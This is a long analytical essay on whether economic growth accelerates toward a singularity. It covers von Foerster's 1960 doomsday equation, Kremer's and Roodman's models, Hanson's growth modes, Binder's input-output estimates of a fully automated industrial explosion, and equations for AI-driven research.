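The manifesto opens with climate breakdown and the depletion of energy and water. Both are harder for Land to treat as interference than a tax is, because a parliament can't repeal the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate. Energy raises a similar problem for his favourite image of modernity, a hydrogen bomb, in which one explosion sets off a larger one. The bomb blows its own fuel apart, so it stops exploding within a fraction of a second.

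An accelerationist can reply with Marx's idea that capital treats every limit as a barrier to be overcome. When wood became scarce in England, people burned coal, and oil, gas and solar power came later. The apparent limit on energy was only a limit on one source. Whether such substitution can continue indefinitely depends on physics, and Land's texts contain very little physics.

Climate damage usually arrives long after the emissions that cause it, and this delay makes fast growth more likely than slow growth to overshoot and crash. An economy with pollution rules could therefore produce more over a century than one without them. Deleuze and Guattari saw the state in roughly this way. They called its police and army "antiproduction", but treated this as a part of production that regulates output and helps firms sell what they make. If they are right, removing the state's limits on growth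 would damage production itself.

Land can reply, as most economists cannot, that harm to people does not necessarily harm the process he describes, because factories that ran without workers would not need harvests to feed a workforce. In *Teleoplexy*, he also writes that if the singularity turned out not to be coming, a full explanation of why would amount to an ecological theory of the Anthropocene, the period in which human activity has reshaped the planet.

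But people still design, repair and pay for the machines. Land calls humanity the "temporary host" of the process. His forecast therefore depends on machines becoming able to do without people before climate damage or energy shortages cripple the economy that builds them, but he gives no date for either.

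## The view that growth accelerates toward a date

Land expects a singularity but gives no date. Other writers have calculated dates from historical data. Over the long run, world population and output have grown faster as they became larger, and a hyperbola fitted to this acceleration reaches infinity in a particular year. People who hold this view treat that year as a deadline by which this pattern must break.

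### Friday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, asked whether the logistic curve applies to people. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as their number rises. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding and protecting itself and might therefore grow faster. If N is the population, this gives

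dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

and the solution is N = K/τ^k, where τ is the number of years left until N becomes infinite. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / τ^0.99, with τ = 2026.87 − t

The typical error was 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. (The paper prints 0.445τ for the doubling time, but its own formula gives 0.50τ.)

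The year 2026.87 falls in mid-November. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day, 13 November, was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) that it was von Foerster's birthday, as reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

For 1960, τ is 66.87. Raising it to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion. The table shows the same calculation for later years.

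| Year | Years left | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 46.87 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 36.87 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 6.87 | 26.6 | just under 8 |

For more than thirty years, the real population was higher than the formula predicted. A 1987 item in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, this was still true in 1994, halfway to the date. Soon afterwards the population fell behind, and by 2020 the formula's prediction was more than three times the real figure.

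The growth rate departed from the formula much earlier than the population total did. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99/τ, which rises from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2% in 1977, 3% in 1994 and 14% in 2020. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that the real rate peaked at just over 2% in 1963 and was below 1% by 2020. So the acceleration ended three years after the paper came out, but the population was far enough ahead of the formula that the totals didn't show this for another three decades. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports a similar point from Cohen, that the paper's picture stopped being right at about the time it was published.

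Even if births had not fallen, the population would have dropped below the curve before 2026. The curve eventually requires the population to grow by 14% in a year, which would mean women of childbearing age having a baby about every 20 months on average.

The date has now passed. The formula gave about 470 billion people for 1 July 2026, while the UN projections republished in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) give 8.30 billion for that day and a growth rate of 0.83% for the year. The UN (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. They also estimate that world fertility fell below the replacement level in 2026 for the first time, according to a Russian news report, APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*.

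The economist Javier Birchenall marked the anniversary with an essay in *Science*. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports his view that von Foerster's hyperbola was more accurate than conventional projections in the 1960s and 1970s, and later failed because von Foerster assumed the demography of his time was permanent. Someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated the growth that followed the invention of farming would have made the same mistake and expected today's population by the year 1000.

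Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, replies that von Foerster's paper was tongue-in-cheek and that its real subject was self-regulation. The text mostly supports this reading. Its forecast is for a population that "grows as it has grown", and it ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population, which would have to cut the birth rate by about half. Von Foerster was a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. He had also trained as a magician, and MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, thinks his sense of stagecraft kept him from revealing that the paper was tongue-in-cheek.

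Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The paper does allow for this, although its equation does not. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). The population is still growing because the death rate has fallen too.

### More people, more techniques

Von Foerster's mechanism was vague. Michael Kremer gave a more definite one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), in which a larger population finds more techniques, and the improved techniques allow it to feed more people.

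Suppose p people work a fixed area of land with technology A and produce A·p^α of food. Here α is between 0 and 1, because adding farmers to the same land brings diminishing returns. Food per person is then A·p^(α−1). Kremer followed Malthus in assuming that the population grows when food per person is above a subsistence level, m, and shrinks when it is below. The population therefore settles where A·p^(α−1) = m, which means

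p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

For technology, Kremer used much the same assumption as Romer. Each person is equally likely to have a new idea, and everyone can use it, so dA/dt = gpA. Technology then grows at the rate gp, and population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast:

(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1−α)

The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1. This result depends on both halves of the argument. Without new techniques, the population would stop growing once it reached the number the land could feed. If extra food did not lead to more people, the stock of techniques would grow at a constant rate.

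The result also depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If we replace Romer's equation with Jones's, the population's growth rate becomes proportional to p^(λ−β(1−α)). With λ at 1, α at 2/3 and Jones's estimate of 3 for β, the exponent is zero, so the growth rate is constant. That estimate comes from modern economies and may not apply to ancient farmers and smiths. But if research worked so differently then, past acceleration is weak evidence about what modern research will do.

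Kremer's population data go back a million years and, in Ord's summary, show that growth rates increased substantially and were roughly proportional to population. This is von Foerster's pattern over a longer period, so the data do little to test the mechanism behind it.

Kremer's comparison of isolated regions is a better test. At the end of the last Ice Age, rising seas separated the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If larger populations discover more techniques, the regions that started with the most people should have had the most advanced technology when contact resumed. Population density is a rough measure of technology, because it shows how many people a given area could feed.

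By Kremer's figures, Eurasia and Africa had about five people per square kilometre in 1500, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. The Americas had cities and farming but did not smelt iron. Australians were hunter-gatherers. The few thousand Tasmanians had even simpler tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

The order matches Kremer's prediction, but Tasmania is a partial exception because its technology was simpler than Australia's, while estimates of its population density range from slightly below Australia's to well above it. The comparison also has only five cases, and the larger regions differed in more than population. Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia had far more plants and animals suitable for farming. That would explain both its dense population and its technical lead, even if large populations were no more inventive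 than small ones.

### Roodman's distribution of dates

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) models world output since 10,000 BCE. The expected growth rate rises with output, as in a hyperbola. Random shocks, such as a plague or a run of inventions, also move output up or down, which changes all later growth. Fitting a single curve would instead treat these shocks as noise with no lasting effect. Because the shocks differ between simulations, output becomes infinite at a different date in each, with a median of 2047.

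Roodman reads the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable over the long run and could soar or plunge, but he does not expect infinite output. When he let growth deplete natural resources in the model, output could collapse. He thinks another economic explosion is likely if the old pattern continues, most plausibly through artificial intelligence, and that people should not laugh off the prediction.

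The 2047 date is weak because the model's only variable is output, so it leaves out births. World output grew by nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and has mostly grown by 3 to 4% since. In the model, this slowdown can only be due to chance, and acceleration should then resume. If growth slowed because the mechanism behind it changed, the date has little basis.

Dates of this kind are hard to predict even if the mechanism does not change. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that they themselves could predict it to within about 10. The error shrinks as the date approaches, but it remains roughly an eighth to a quarter of the time left.

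Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result for a model in which improvements arrive at random, and more often as capability rises. Even if forecasters know the model's parameters exactly, their uncertainty about the date stays a fixed proportion of the expected time left. If they don't know how strong the feedback is, and it may be only just strong enough for a singularity, the expected wait is infinite even when a singularity is certain.

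### Why the curve bent

In Kremer's loop, people develop techniques, techniques produce food and other goods, and these goods support more people. When families first became richer, more of their children survived, but as incomes rose further, people had fewer children, so the last step stopped holding. Demographers call this change the demographic transition.

Several factors probably explain the fall in birth rates. Parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births to reach the family size they want. Schooling makes each child more expensive, and better jobs for women raise the cost of time away from work. Contraception makes it easier to act on these preferences. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026) reports that the world average fell from about four births per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now.

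Births fell while food and income per person were rising, which is different from reaching a ceiling. Kremer allowed for this in an extended version of his model, in which population growth first rises with income and then falls.

Without the third link, growth is no longer hyperbolic. If population is constant, Kremer's equation for technology becomes Romer's, which gives exponential growth at best. Alexander (2019) says in *1960* that the loss of this link cancelled the singularity.

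### Smooth acceleration or separate jumps

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) instead describes the same history as three long periods of roughly exponential growth. World output doubled about every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years or so under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. The growth rate was nearly constant within each period and jumped by a factor of about a hundred from one period to the next, rather than rising steadily with output.

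On this reading, growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century because the industrial mode had reached its normal speed. Hanson still expects another jump. Each earlier mode multiplied output by a few hundred before the next one took over. At the industrial rate, output takes about 120 years to double eight times, a 256-fold increase, so he thinks a new mode could arrive within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. He rightly calls this evidence weak, since there have been only two past transitions.

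Hanson's sequence of growth modes can lead to a singularity, as the hyperbola does. If every mode lasts for the same number of doublings and grows a hundred times faster than the last, each takes a hundredth of the time, and all the modes after industry would fit into about 1% of the length of the industrial one. The two accounts differ on whether the growth rate between jumps can help predict when the next jump will come. On Hanson's account it can't, so fitting a smooth curve to the data produces a date with false precision.

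The ancient data are too uncertain to settle this easily. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million people for the year 0, while modern estimates range from about 170 million to 400 million. The 7% error measured only how well the curve matched the estimates he and his colleagues had collected. Figures for ancient output are even less reliable, because most are population estimates multiplied by an assumed income per person.

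The hyperbola fits the first millennium especially poorly. It implies that world population doubled between the years 0 and 1000, but *The World at Six Billion* (1999), a United Nations report, estimates 300 million at the start and 310 million at the end. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argues that the early figures are too unreliable to support the claim that growth accelerated steadily, and that a jump around the Industrial Revolution would explain much of the pattern.

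Erdil and Besiroglu grant that people can reasonably debate the quality of the data and how well smooth models fit it, but they think such models still capture the main pattern. They are right that growth is far faster now than in the Stone Age, and no plausible error in the data could reverse that. But forecasting a date also requires knowing the shape of the acceleration, which the data do not establish.

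### If workers could be manufactured

Proponents reply that although rich societies do not use their extra income to have more children, they could repair the broken link by spending it on machines that do people's work, including research. Alexander suggests that artificial intelligence might revive the singularity by converting money into researchers.

Erdil and Besiroglu work out how strong this new loop would have to be for growth to accelerate. They write output as A·K^b, where A is technology and K now includes machines that replace workers as well as ordinary capital. They infer from the estimates of Bloom and colleagues that 1% more research input eventually raises A by about 0.32%. Doubling all inputs then multiplies output by 2^(b+0.32). Growth accelerates if this is more than 2, so b has to be above 0.68. If twice as many machines can do twice as much work, b is 1 and output rises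 about 2.5-fold.

This acceleration requires machines that can replace people in nearly all work. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, with explosive growth defined as a rise in world output of more than 30% in a year. They warn against high confidence because the forecast applies economic models to conditions in which no one has tested them.

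If machines replaced workers and growth then accelerated, that would be good evidence that a shortage of people had caused the slowdown. It would not support von Foerster's date or Roodman's, because their curves describe a loop in which each new worker took at least 15 years to grow up. A loop that runs through factories could be much faster or run short of something else. Its speed would depend on how long machines take to build more machines, which can't be estimated from the history of human births.

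## The view that self-reproducing industry grows fast until it meets a distant ceiling

If machines could do all the work of making machines, industry could grow as fast as it could copy itself. People who hold this view estimate that, even with present methods, output would double about once a year. It would keep doubling until energy or materials ran short, at a level far above today's. The estimates of speed combine the mathematician John von Neumann's growth model with the economist Wassily Leontief's input-output tables, both developed in the 1930s.

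### Von Neumann's expanding economy

In von Neumann's model, an economy consists of processes that turn some goods into others in fixed proportions, and doubling all the inputs doubles the output. Everything the economy makes goes back into production. He treated workers the same way, counting their food and clothing as inputs and assuming their number could grow without limit.

In any mix of processes, the good that grows most slowly eventually holds back the rest. The best mix makes that slowest good grow as fast as possible. Its growth rate in that mix is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest balanced growth the economy can sustain when it reinvests all its output.

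Suppose an economy makes only machines and steel. Building a machine uses up one unit of steel, and making a unit of steel uses up 0.2 units. Building one machine a year occupies 0.5 machines, and making one unit of steel a year occupies 0.4 machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Let m be the yearly output of machines and s the yearly output of steel. Steel goes to the machine builders and back into steelmaking, so s = m + 0.2s, which means that 1.25 units of steel go with each machine. The stock of machines this requires is

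0.5m + 0.4 × 1.25m = m

so the stock equals one year's output. The economy builds as many machines in a year as it already has, loses a tenth, and grows by 90% a year. With 100 machines, 50 build machines and 50 make steel.

Now suppose that every machine needs a human worker, and the number of workers grows by 1% a year. Extra machines would stand idle, so growth falls to 1%, even though the machines are as good at making machines as before. With a stock of 100 machines, the economy needs only 11 new ones a year, ten as replacements and one to add to the stock. Making these and their steel occupies 11 machines, leaving 89 to make consumer goods.

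If each machine needs a robot instead of a worker, growth depends on how much steel and machine time it takes to build the robot. If the robot wears out as fast as the machine it operates, growth is 81% when the robot takes a tenth as much steel and machine time to build as the machine, and 40% when it takes the same amount.

The calculation works for any number of goods. Let x be the list of yearly outputs, A the table of inputs that each unit of output uses up, K the table of equipment and buildings it ties up, and D the table of yearly replacements. If nobody consumes anything, then

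x = Ax + Dx + K·dx/dt

In balanced growth every output rises at the same rate g, so dx/dt = gx and

(I − A − D)x = gKx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. If every good directly or indirectly helps to make every other good, only one value of g goes with positive amounts of them all.

### Leontief's input-output tables

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. The column for aircraft, like a recipe, lists the aluminium, electronics and electricity that go into a dollar's worth of aircraft. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, recounts that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of per cent of the actual figure. Military planners then used the method to estimate how fast industry could rearm.

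These tables supply A in the equation above. K and D come from other official statistics, on the equipment and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, combined all three in a 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

### Binder's calculation

Binder used the American tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries. He assumed that artificial intelligence and robots do all the work, that industry otherwise keeps its 2017 methods, and that it reinvests everything it makes. He also assumed no foreign trade, so he treated imports as if American industry made them by its own methods.

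The growth rate depends on how many hours a week the plants run. The table shows the rate for four cases, each with free labour, with Binder's central estimate of the cost of robots and computers, and with ten times that cost.

| How industry uses its plants | Free labour | Central costs | Costs × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As now | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| At full capacity within present shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
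| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week, without stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

These are continuous rates per year. At the central rate of 0.79, output doubles in 0.88 years and is 2.2 times as high after one year, because new machines help make more machines within the same year.

Robots hardly slow the economy down because they pay for themselves quickly. Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000. If it works almost nonstop at tasks that would pay a person $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and earns back its price in six weeks. He also uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the processing power needed to match a human brain, which implies that a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. Robot makers and data centres together account for less than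 2% of output.

The computing estimate is the weaker of the two because Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, while the most expensive case in the table allows for only a factor of ten. On 9 May 2026, Binder revised his assumptions about robots and computing to make them more realistic, which lowered the growth rates moderately.

In an economy growing this fast, construction would rise from today's 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. The result also holds for other rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 rich countries and set aside Britain and Ireland, whose data he distrusts. The other rates run from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The rate for the United States is 0.54, a little below the 0.61 from its detailed tables.

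None of this growth comes from new ideas. In Solow's and Jones's models, lasting growth in income per person requires new ideas because workers can't be manufactured, whereas Binder's economy can manufacture them. The economists Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating all production would raise growth dramatically, but automating research alone might not.

Old production methods might even allow faster growth than new ones. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that the free-labour growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. Over that time firms replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per unit of output. With free labour, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment would copy itself sooner than a 2017 mill with five workers and much more equipment. If robots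 made labour cheap, some of the old methods would be worth using again. Manufacturers could also do without offices and build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. With such changes, Binder estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months, though he is less sure of these figures.

### Depletion, delays and consumption

A fast-growing industry would soon have to mine poorer deposits. Binder finds that growth falls from the central rate of 0.79 to 0.70 if all mining and drilling needs twice as much capital per unit of output, and to 0.32 if it needs ten times as much. Most of this effect comes from oil and gas. Poorer metal ores alone would lower the rate by about 0.02.

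Copper is the metal that worries him most. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy ten times the present size would bring miners close to that point. But manufacturers could use aluminium in most electrical equipment, though the equipment would be somewhat bulkier.

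Oil would run short much earlier. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain, and Binder estimates that building an economy twice as large would take 700 to 1,000 billion of them. Building one five times as large would take more oil than remains. When a reader pointed out online that companies already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel, Binder agreed that his limit applies only to today's methods. Coal could last much longer, but he thinks burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

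He therefore also models an economy that runs entirely on electricity without fossil fuels. At the costs expected for 2030, the growth rate is 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, and 0.50 with nuclear power.

Construction takes time as well. In the machine-and-steel economy, suppose that a new machine enters service τ years after the factory makes it. The machines entering service today date from a time when output was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ), so

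g + 0.1 = e^(−gτ)

A six-month delay lowers growth from 90% to 63%, and a one-year delay lowers it to 50%. Delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. Doubling the machines' productivity would raise growth from 90% to 190% without a delay, but only from 50% to 80% with a one-year delay.

Binder's main estimate assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Since builders add materials throughout the work, an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

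The next table adds these effects one after another. The last row assumes that people divide output between consumption and investment according to a standard economic model of saving.

| Added assumption | Day and night, with stops | Every hour of the week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.20 |
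| Construction delays | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With delays but no consumption, output doubles in about 14 months in the first column and 9 months in the second. With consumption, doubling takes 2.2 and 1.2 years. Binder thinks people might reinvest more than the last row assumes, because anyone who does so soon overtakes everyone else. If two countries could both grow at 0.8 a year and one consumed half its output, the other would be twice its size after two years.

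The third row's figure of 0.70 looks too high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. Binder says that it covers the switch to renewable power, but his own figures for full electrification are 0.45 and 0.50. A rough correction for the same construction delays lowers those to about 0.40 and 0.44, so the economy would double every 19 to 21 months if nothing were consumed. That is still far faster than any large economy has ever grown.

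### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy could not immediately grow at these rates, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In the machine-and-steel economy, for example, if 80 of the 100 machines make steel and only 20 build machines, the economy produces 40 machines a year instead of 100. Even if every new machine goes into machine building and nobody replaces worn-out machines in the steelworks, reaching the right proportions takes about eight months.

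The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with a simple version of the real transition. Investors put a fraction f of the existing economy's output, Y, into a fully automated sector. That sector reinvests all it makes, so its capital K grows according to

dK/dt = gK + fY

and after t years K = (fY/g)(e^(gt) − 1). The amount they invest matters less than one might expect. With 13% of output, total production doubles in about five years, and with 0.1% it doubles in about twelve, because compound growth makes up for most of the smaller start.

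Binder then follows 71 industries separately while holding consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start out small. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. If plants run day and night and new equipment works immediately, the first doubling of utilities takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. With average delays of half a year and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. Converting existing buildings and equipment to the new purpose would save a few months at most, since people still need most of them and houses are poorly suited to be factories.

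These years begin when machines can do all the work. Investors might hesitate at first, and the earliest automated building sites would probably be slow. But much automation may already be in place by then, which would shorten the transition.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Binder mostly holds technology constant, while Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, ask how growth would speed up as robots improved. They call it a "rough research note" and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

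In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, artificial intelligence directs human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and the software advises them and reorganises the factory around them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would double as office workers lost their jobs. Together, these changes would produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. The doubling of manual workers is doubtful because, as a reader pointed out, they already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so there are too few office workers to double their number.

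In the second stage, robots run the factories and build more robots. The world's stock of industrial robots last took six years to double. To estimate how fast robots could double without human labour, Davidson and Hadshar compare the value American manufacturers produced in 2022, about $2.6 trillion, with the $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings they use. This suggests a doubling time of about two years, which better management by artificial intelligence might cut to one year or less. The ratio leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the manufacturers, so Binder's tables are a better guide. The note also gives inconsistent estimates, about a year in its main text and "a few years" in its appendix.

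The doublings would then get shorter. Products tend to become cheaper as manufacturers gain experience, and if robots cost half as much to make, a given industry can make them twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar guess from past cost declines in other industries that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. This is hyperbolic growth. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before, and the number of robots in the model reaches infinity in less than five years.

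The third stage is nanotechnology, in which molecular-scale machines build things. Smaller objects are generally quicker to make, and small organisms multiply faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their number in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Animals with brains can already multiply at this speed, but fruit flies need other organisms for food and produce only their own offspring.

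Davidson and Hadshar also extend the trend in costs until robots fill the Earth. Depending on how fast costs fall, the final doubling time is a few days, a few hours or less than a second. These results are too far apart for the trend to be evidence for any particular speed. Both authors warn that factories and infrastructure may improve more slowly than robots and slow the robots' growth.

### Where the growth would stop

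Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to set the ceiling on Earth. The planet receives about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight. With 5% of it, industry could run 10^14 robots that each use 100 watts, as a human body does. That is about 12,000 robots for every person alive. Growth would then have to slow until industry could expand beyond Earth.

This ceiling is distant in size but not in time. Five per cent of sunlight is roughly 500 times the power that people use now. At 3% a year, growth would take about 207 years to multiply energy use by 500, but at Binder's rate of 0.59 it would take under 11. (The heat that so much industry gave off might lower the ceiling.)

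Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials would stop growth earlier, partly because shortages have never capped economic growth before. A reader objected that humanity spent most of its history at the Malthusian limit, where land did hold output back. This is a good objection, and Kremer's model of early growth assumes the same limit. A better argument for their view is that living bodies consist mostly of abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen, so capable machines need not depend on rare ones.

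Binder's calculation has no ceiling because, in his equation, all inputs can always be doubled. He thinks there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, and he expects new technology to transform production long before minerals run short. His tables would no longer apply after that transformation.

### Chips, batteries and buyers

Several readers of Binder's posts doubted that particular industries could keep up. One argued that the most advanced computer chips might be the main bottleneck, because a complicated industry with long lead times may not be able to double every year no matter how much money it gets. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that planners could allow for long lead times by expanding the industry earlier. But he admitted that he had not studied it in detail and his tables might hide a bottleneck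 inside a larger sector.

His reply does not settle the matter, because an input-output table shows what it takes to make a dollar's worth of chips in an industry that is already running, not whether the few firms that build the most advanced chip-making equipment could double their output every year. Another reader suggested using older kinds of chip, which are easier to make in quantity. That would raise the cost of computing, but the economy would still double in about a year and a half if robots and computing both cost ten times as much.

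A second reader objected that four hours of batteries are far too few to make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. More batteries would push the growth rate of a solar economy below 0.45. Nuclear plants avoid this problem but take years to build. With an average delay of two years for buildings, even the fossil-fuel economy slows from 0.79 to less than 0.5.

The most basic doubt is about demand. A reader asked who would buy a new car every other day. Others answered that an automated industry sells mainly to itself, and that governments could spend any amount on an arms race. The first reader replied that those are special circumstances and not how an economy normally works.

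Ordinary demand could absorb much growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But a tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings. Once that demand was met, growth would depend on new wants, as Marx expected, or on rivalry between owners and states.

### A possible rate and a likely one

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest growth that a set of production methods allows, not a prediction of actual growth. Binder calculates that the American economy of 2017 could have grown by 61% a year if labour had been free, but it actually grew by 2 to 3%.

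To turn the possible rate into a forecast, we would have to know whether and when machines will be able to do nearly all industrial work. Binder says current systems are not close to this, and nobody knows whether it will happen in 2030 or 2050. He does not claim that his tables bear on the question. In his view, economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, which may be right. A few tasks that resist automation could also slow growth. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

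This growth also depends on people allowing it. Davidson and Hadshar write that none of their stages is inevitable, because people may choose not to expand industry beyond some point. Binder doubts that such a choice would last. If one country banned the robots, another could build them, grow rich within a few years and gain a much larger arsenal, so every government would have to keep refusing. But that is a judgement about politics, and his growth rates support it only by showing how much a country might gain by going first.

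## Whether the feedback strengthens, and how quickly each round can run

Binder's automated economy settles at a constant growth rate because it copies factories without improving them. For growth to keep accelerating, each improvement has to bring the next one sooner. The six views first disagree about whether this will happen. Most growth economists expect improvements to become harder to find, while people who expect a singularity think machines could do research fast enough to compensate. The answer depends on how much each round of feedback adds and on the generation time, which is how long one complete round takes.

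### When machines do the research

In Jones's idea equation, dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β), L is the number of researchers, and a richer economy cannot manufacture more of them. Ord explains how the equation changes when computers supply all the research labour. Let C be the computing power devoted to research and A the efficiency of the software, so that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research. Then L = CA, and

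dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, growth is hyperbolic when λ exceeds β (the exponent is then above 1), exponential when the two are equal, and slowing when λ is smaller.

When A doubles, research labour also doubles, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ. But the easier ideas have already been found, which slows it by a factor of 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table applies this to the two values of β that Bloom and colleagues' measurements imply, and to a third pair of values for AI software.

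| Kind of research | λ | β | Next doubling takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American economy as a whole | 1 | 3 | 4 times as long |
| Density of computer chips | 1 | 0.2 | 0.57 times as long |
| AI software, illustration | 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.76 times as long |

For illustration, Li and colleagues use the values in the last row, which they took from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and others on automating AI research. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together take another 14.5 months, so the singularity comes after 19 months.

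A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since duplicated work keeps Jones's λ at or below 1. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, each doubling would take slightly longer than the one before, and there would be no singularity. But past data constrain the ratio of λ to β more tightly than either number alone, so a lower λ would probably require a lower β.

Ord calls the process the equation describes a "labour explosion", because A measures how much research a given computer can do. This is narrower than machines becoming ever more intelligent. He thinks the equation may give a lower bound, since the machines could also work on improving their intelligence.

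### Estimates of the ratio

With human researchers, the long-run growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. Each doubling of research input then brings λ/β doublings of A, so one can estimate λ/β from past data by dividing the number of doublings of A by the number of doublings of research input.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 9.5 doublings of efficiency. If research input rose 100-fold over the same years, efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of input. If input rose 1,000-fold, the figure is 0.95. Outsiders don't know which is closer. The paper lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI laboratories, and how they divide their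 research spending, among the biggest unknowns.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) collects several estimates. The research organisation Epoch found ratios between 0.8 and 3.5 for software efficiency in different fields. Davidson and Houlden adjusted for improvements other than efficiency and for differences between past and automated research, and estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The illustrative values in the table give 1.39. Li and colleagues also cite an estimate with a 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09.

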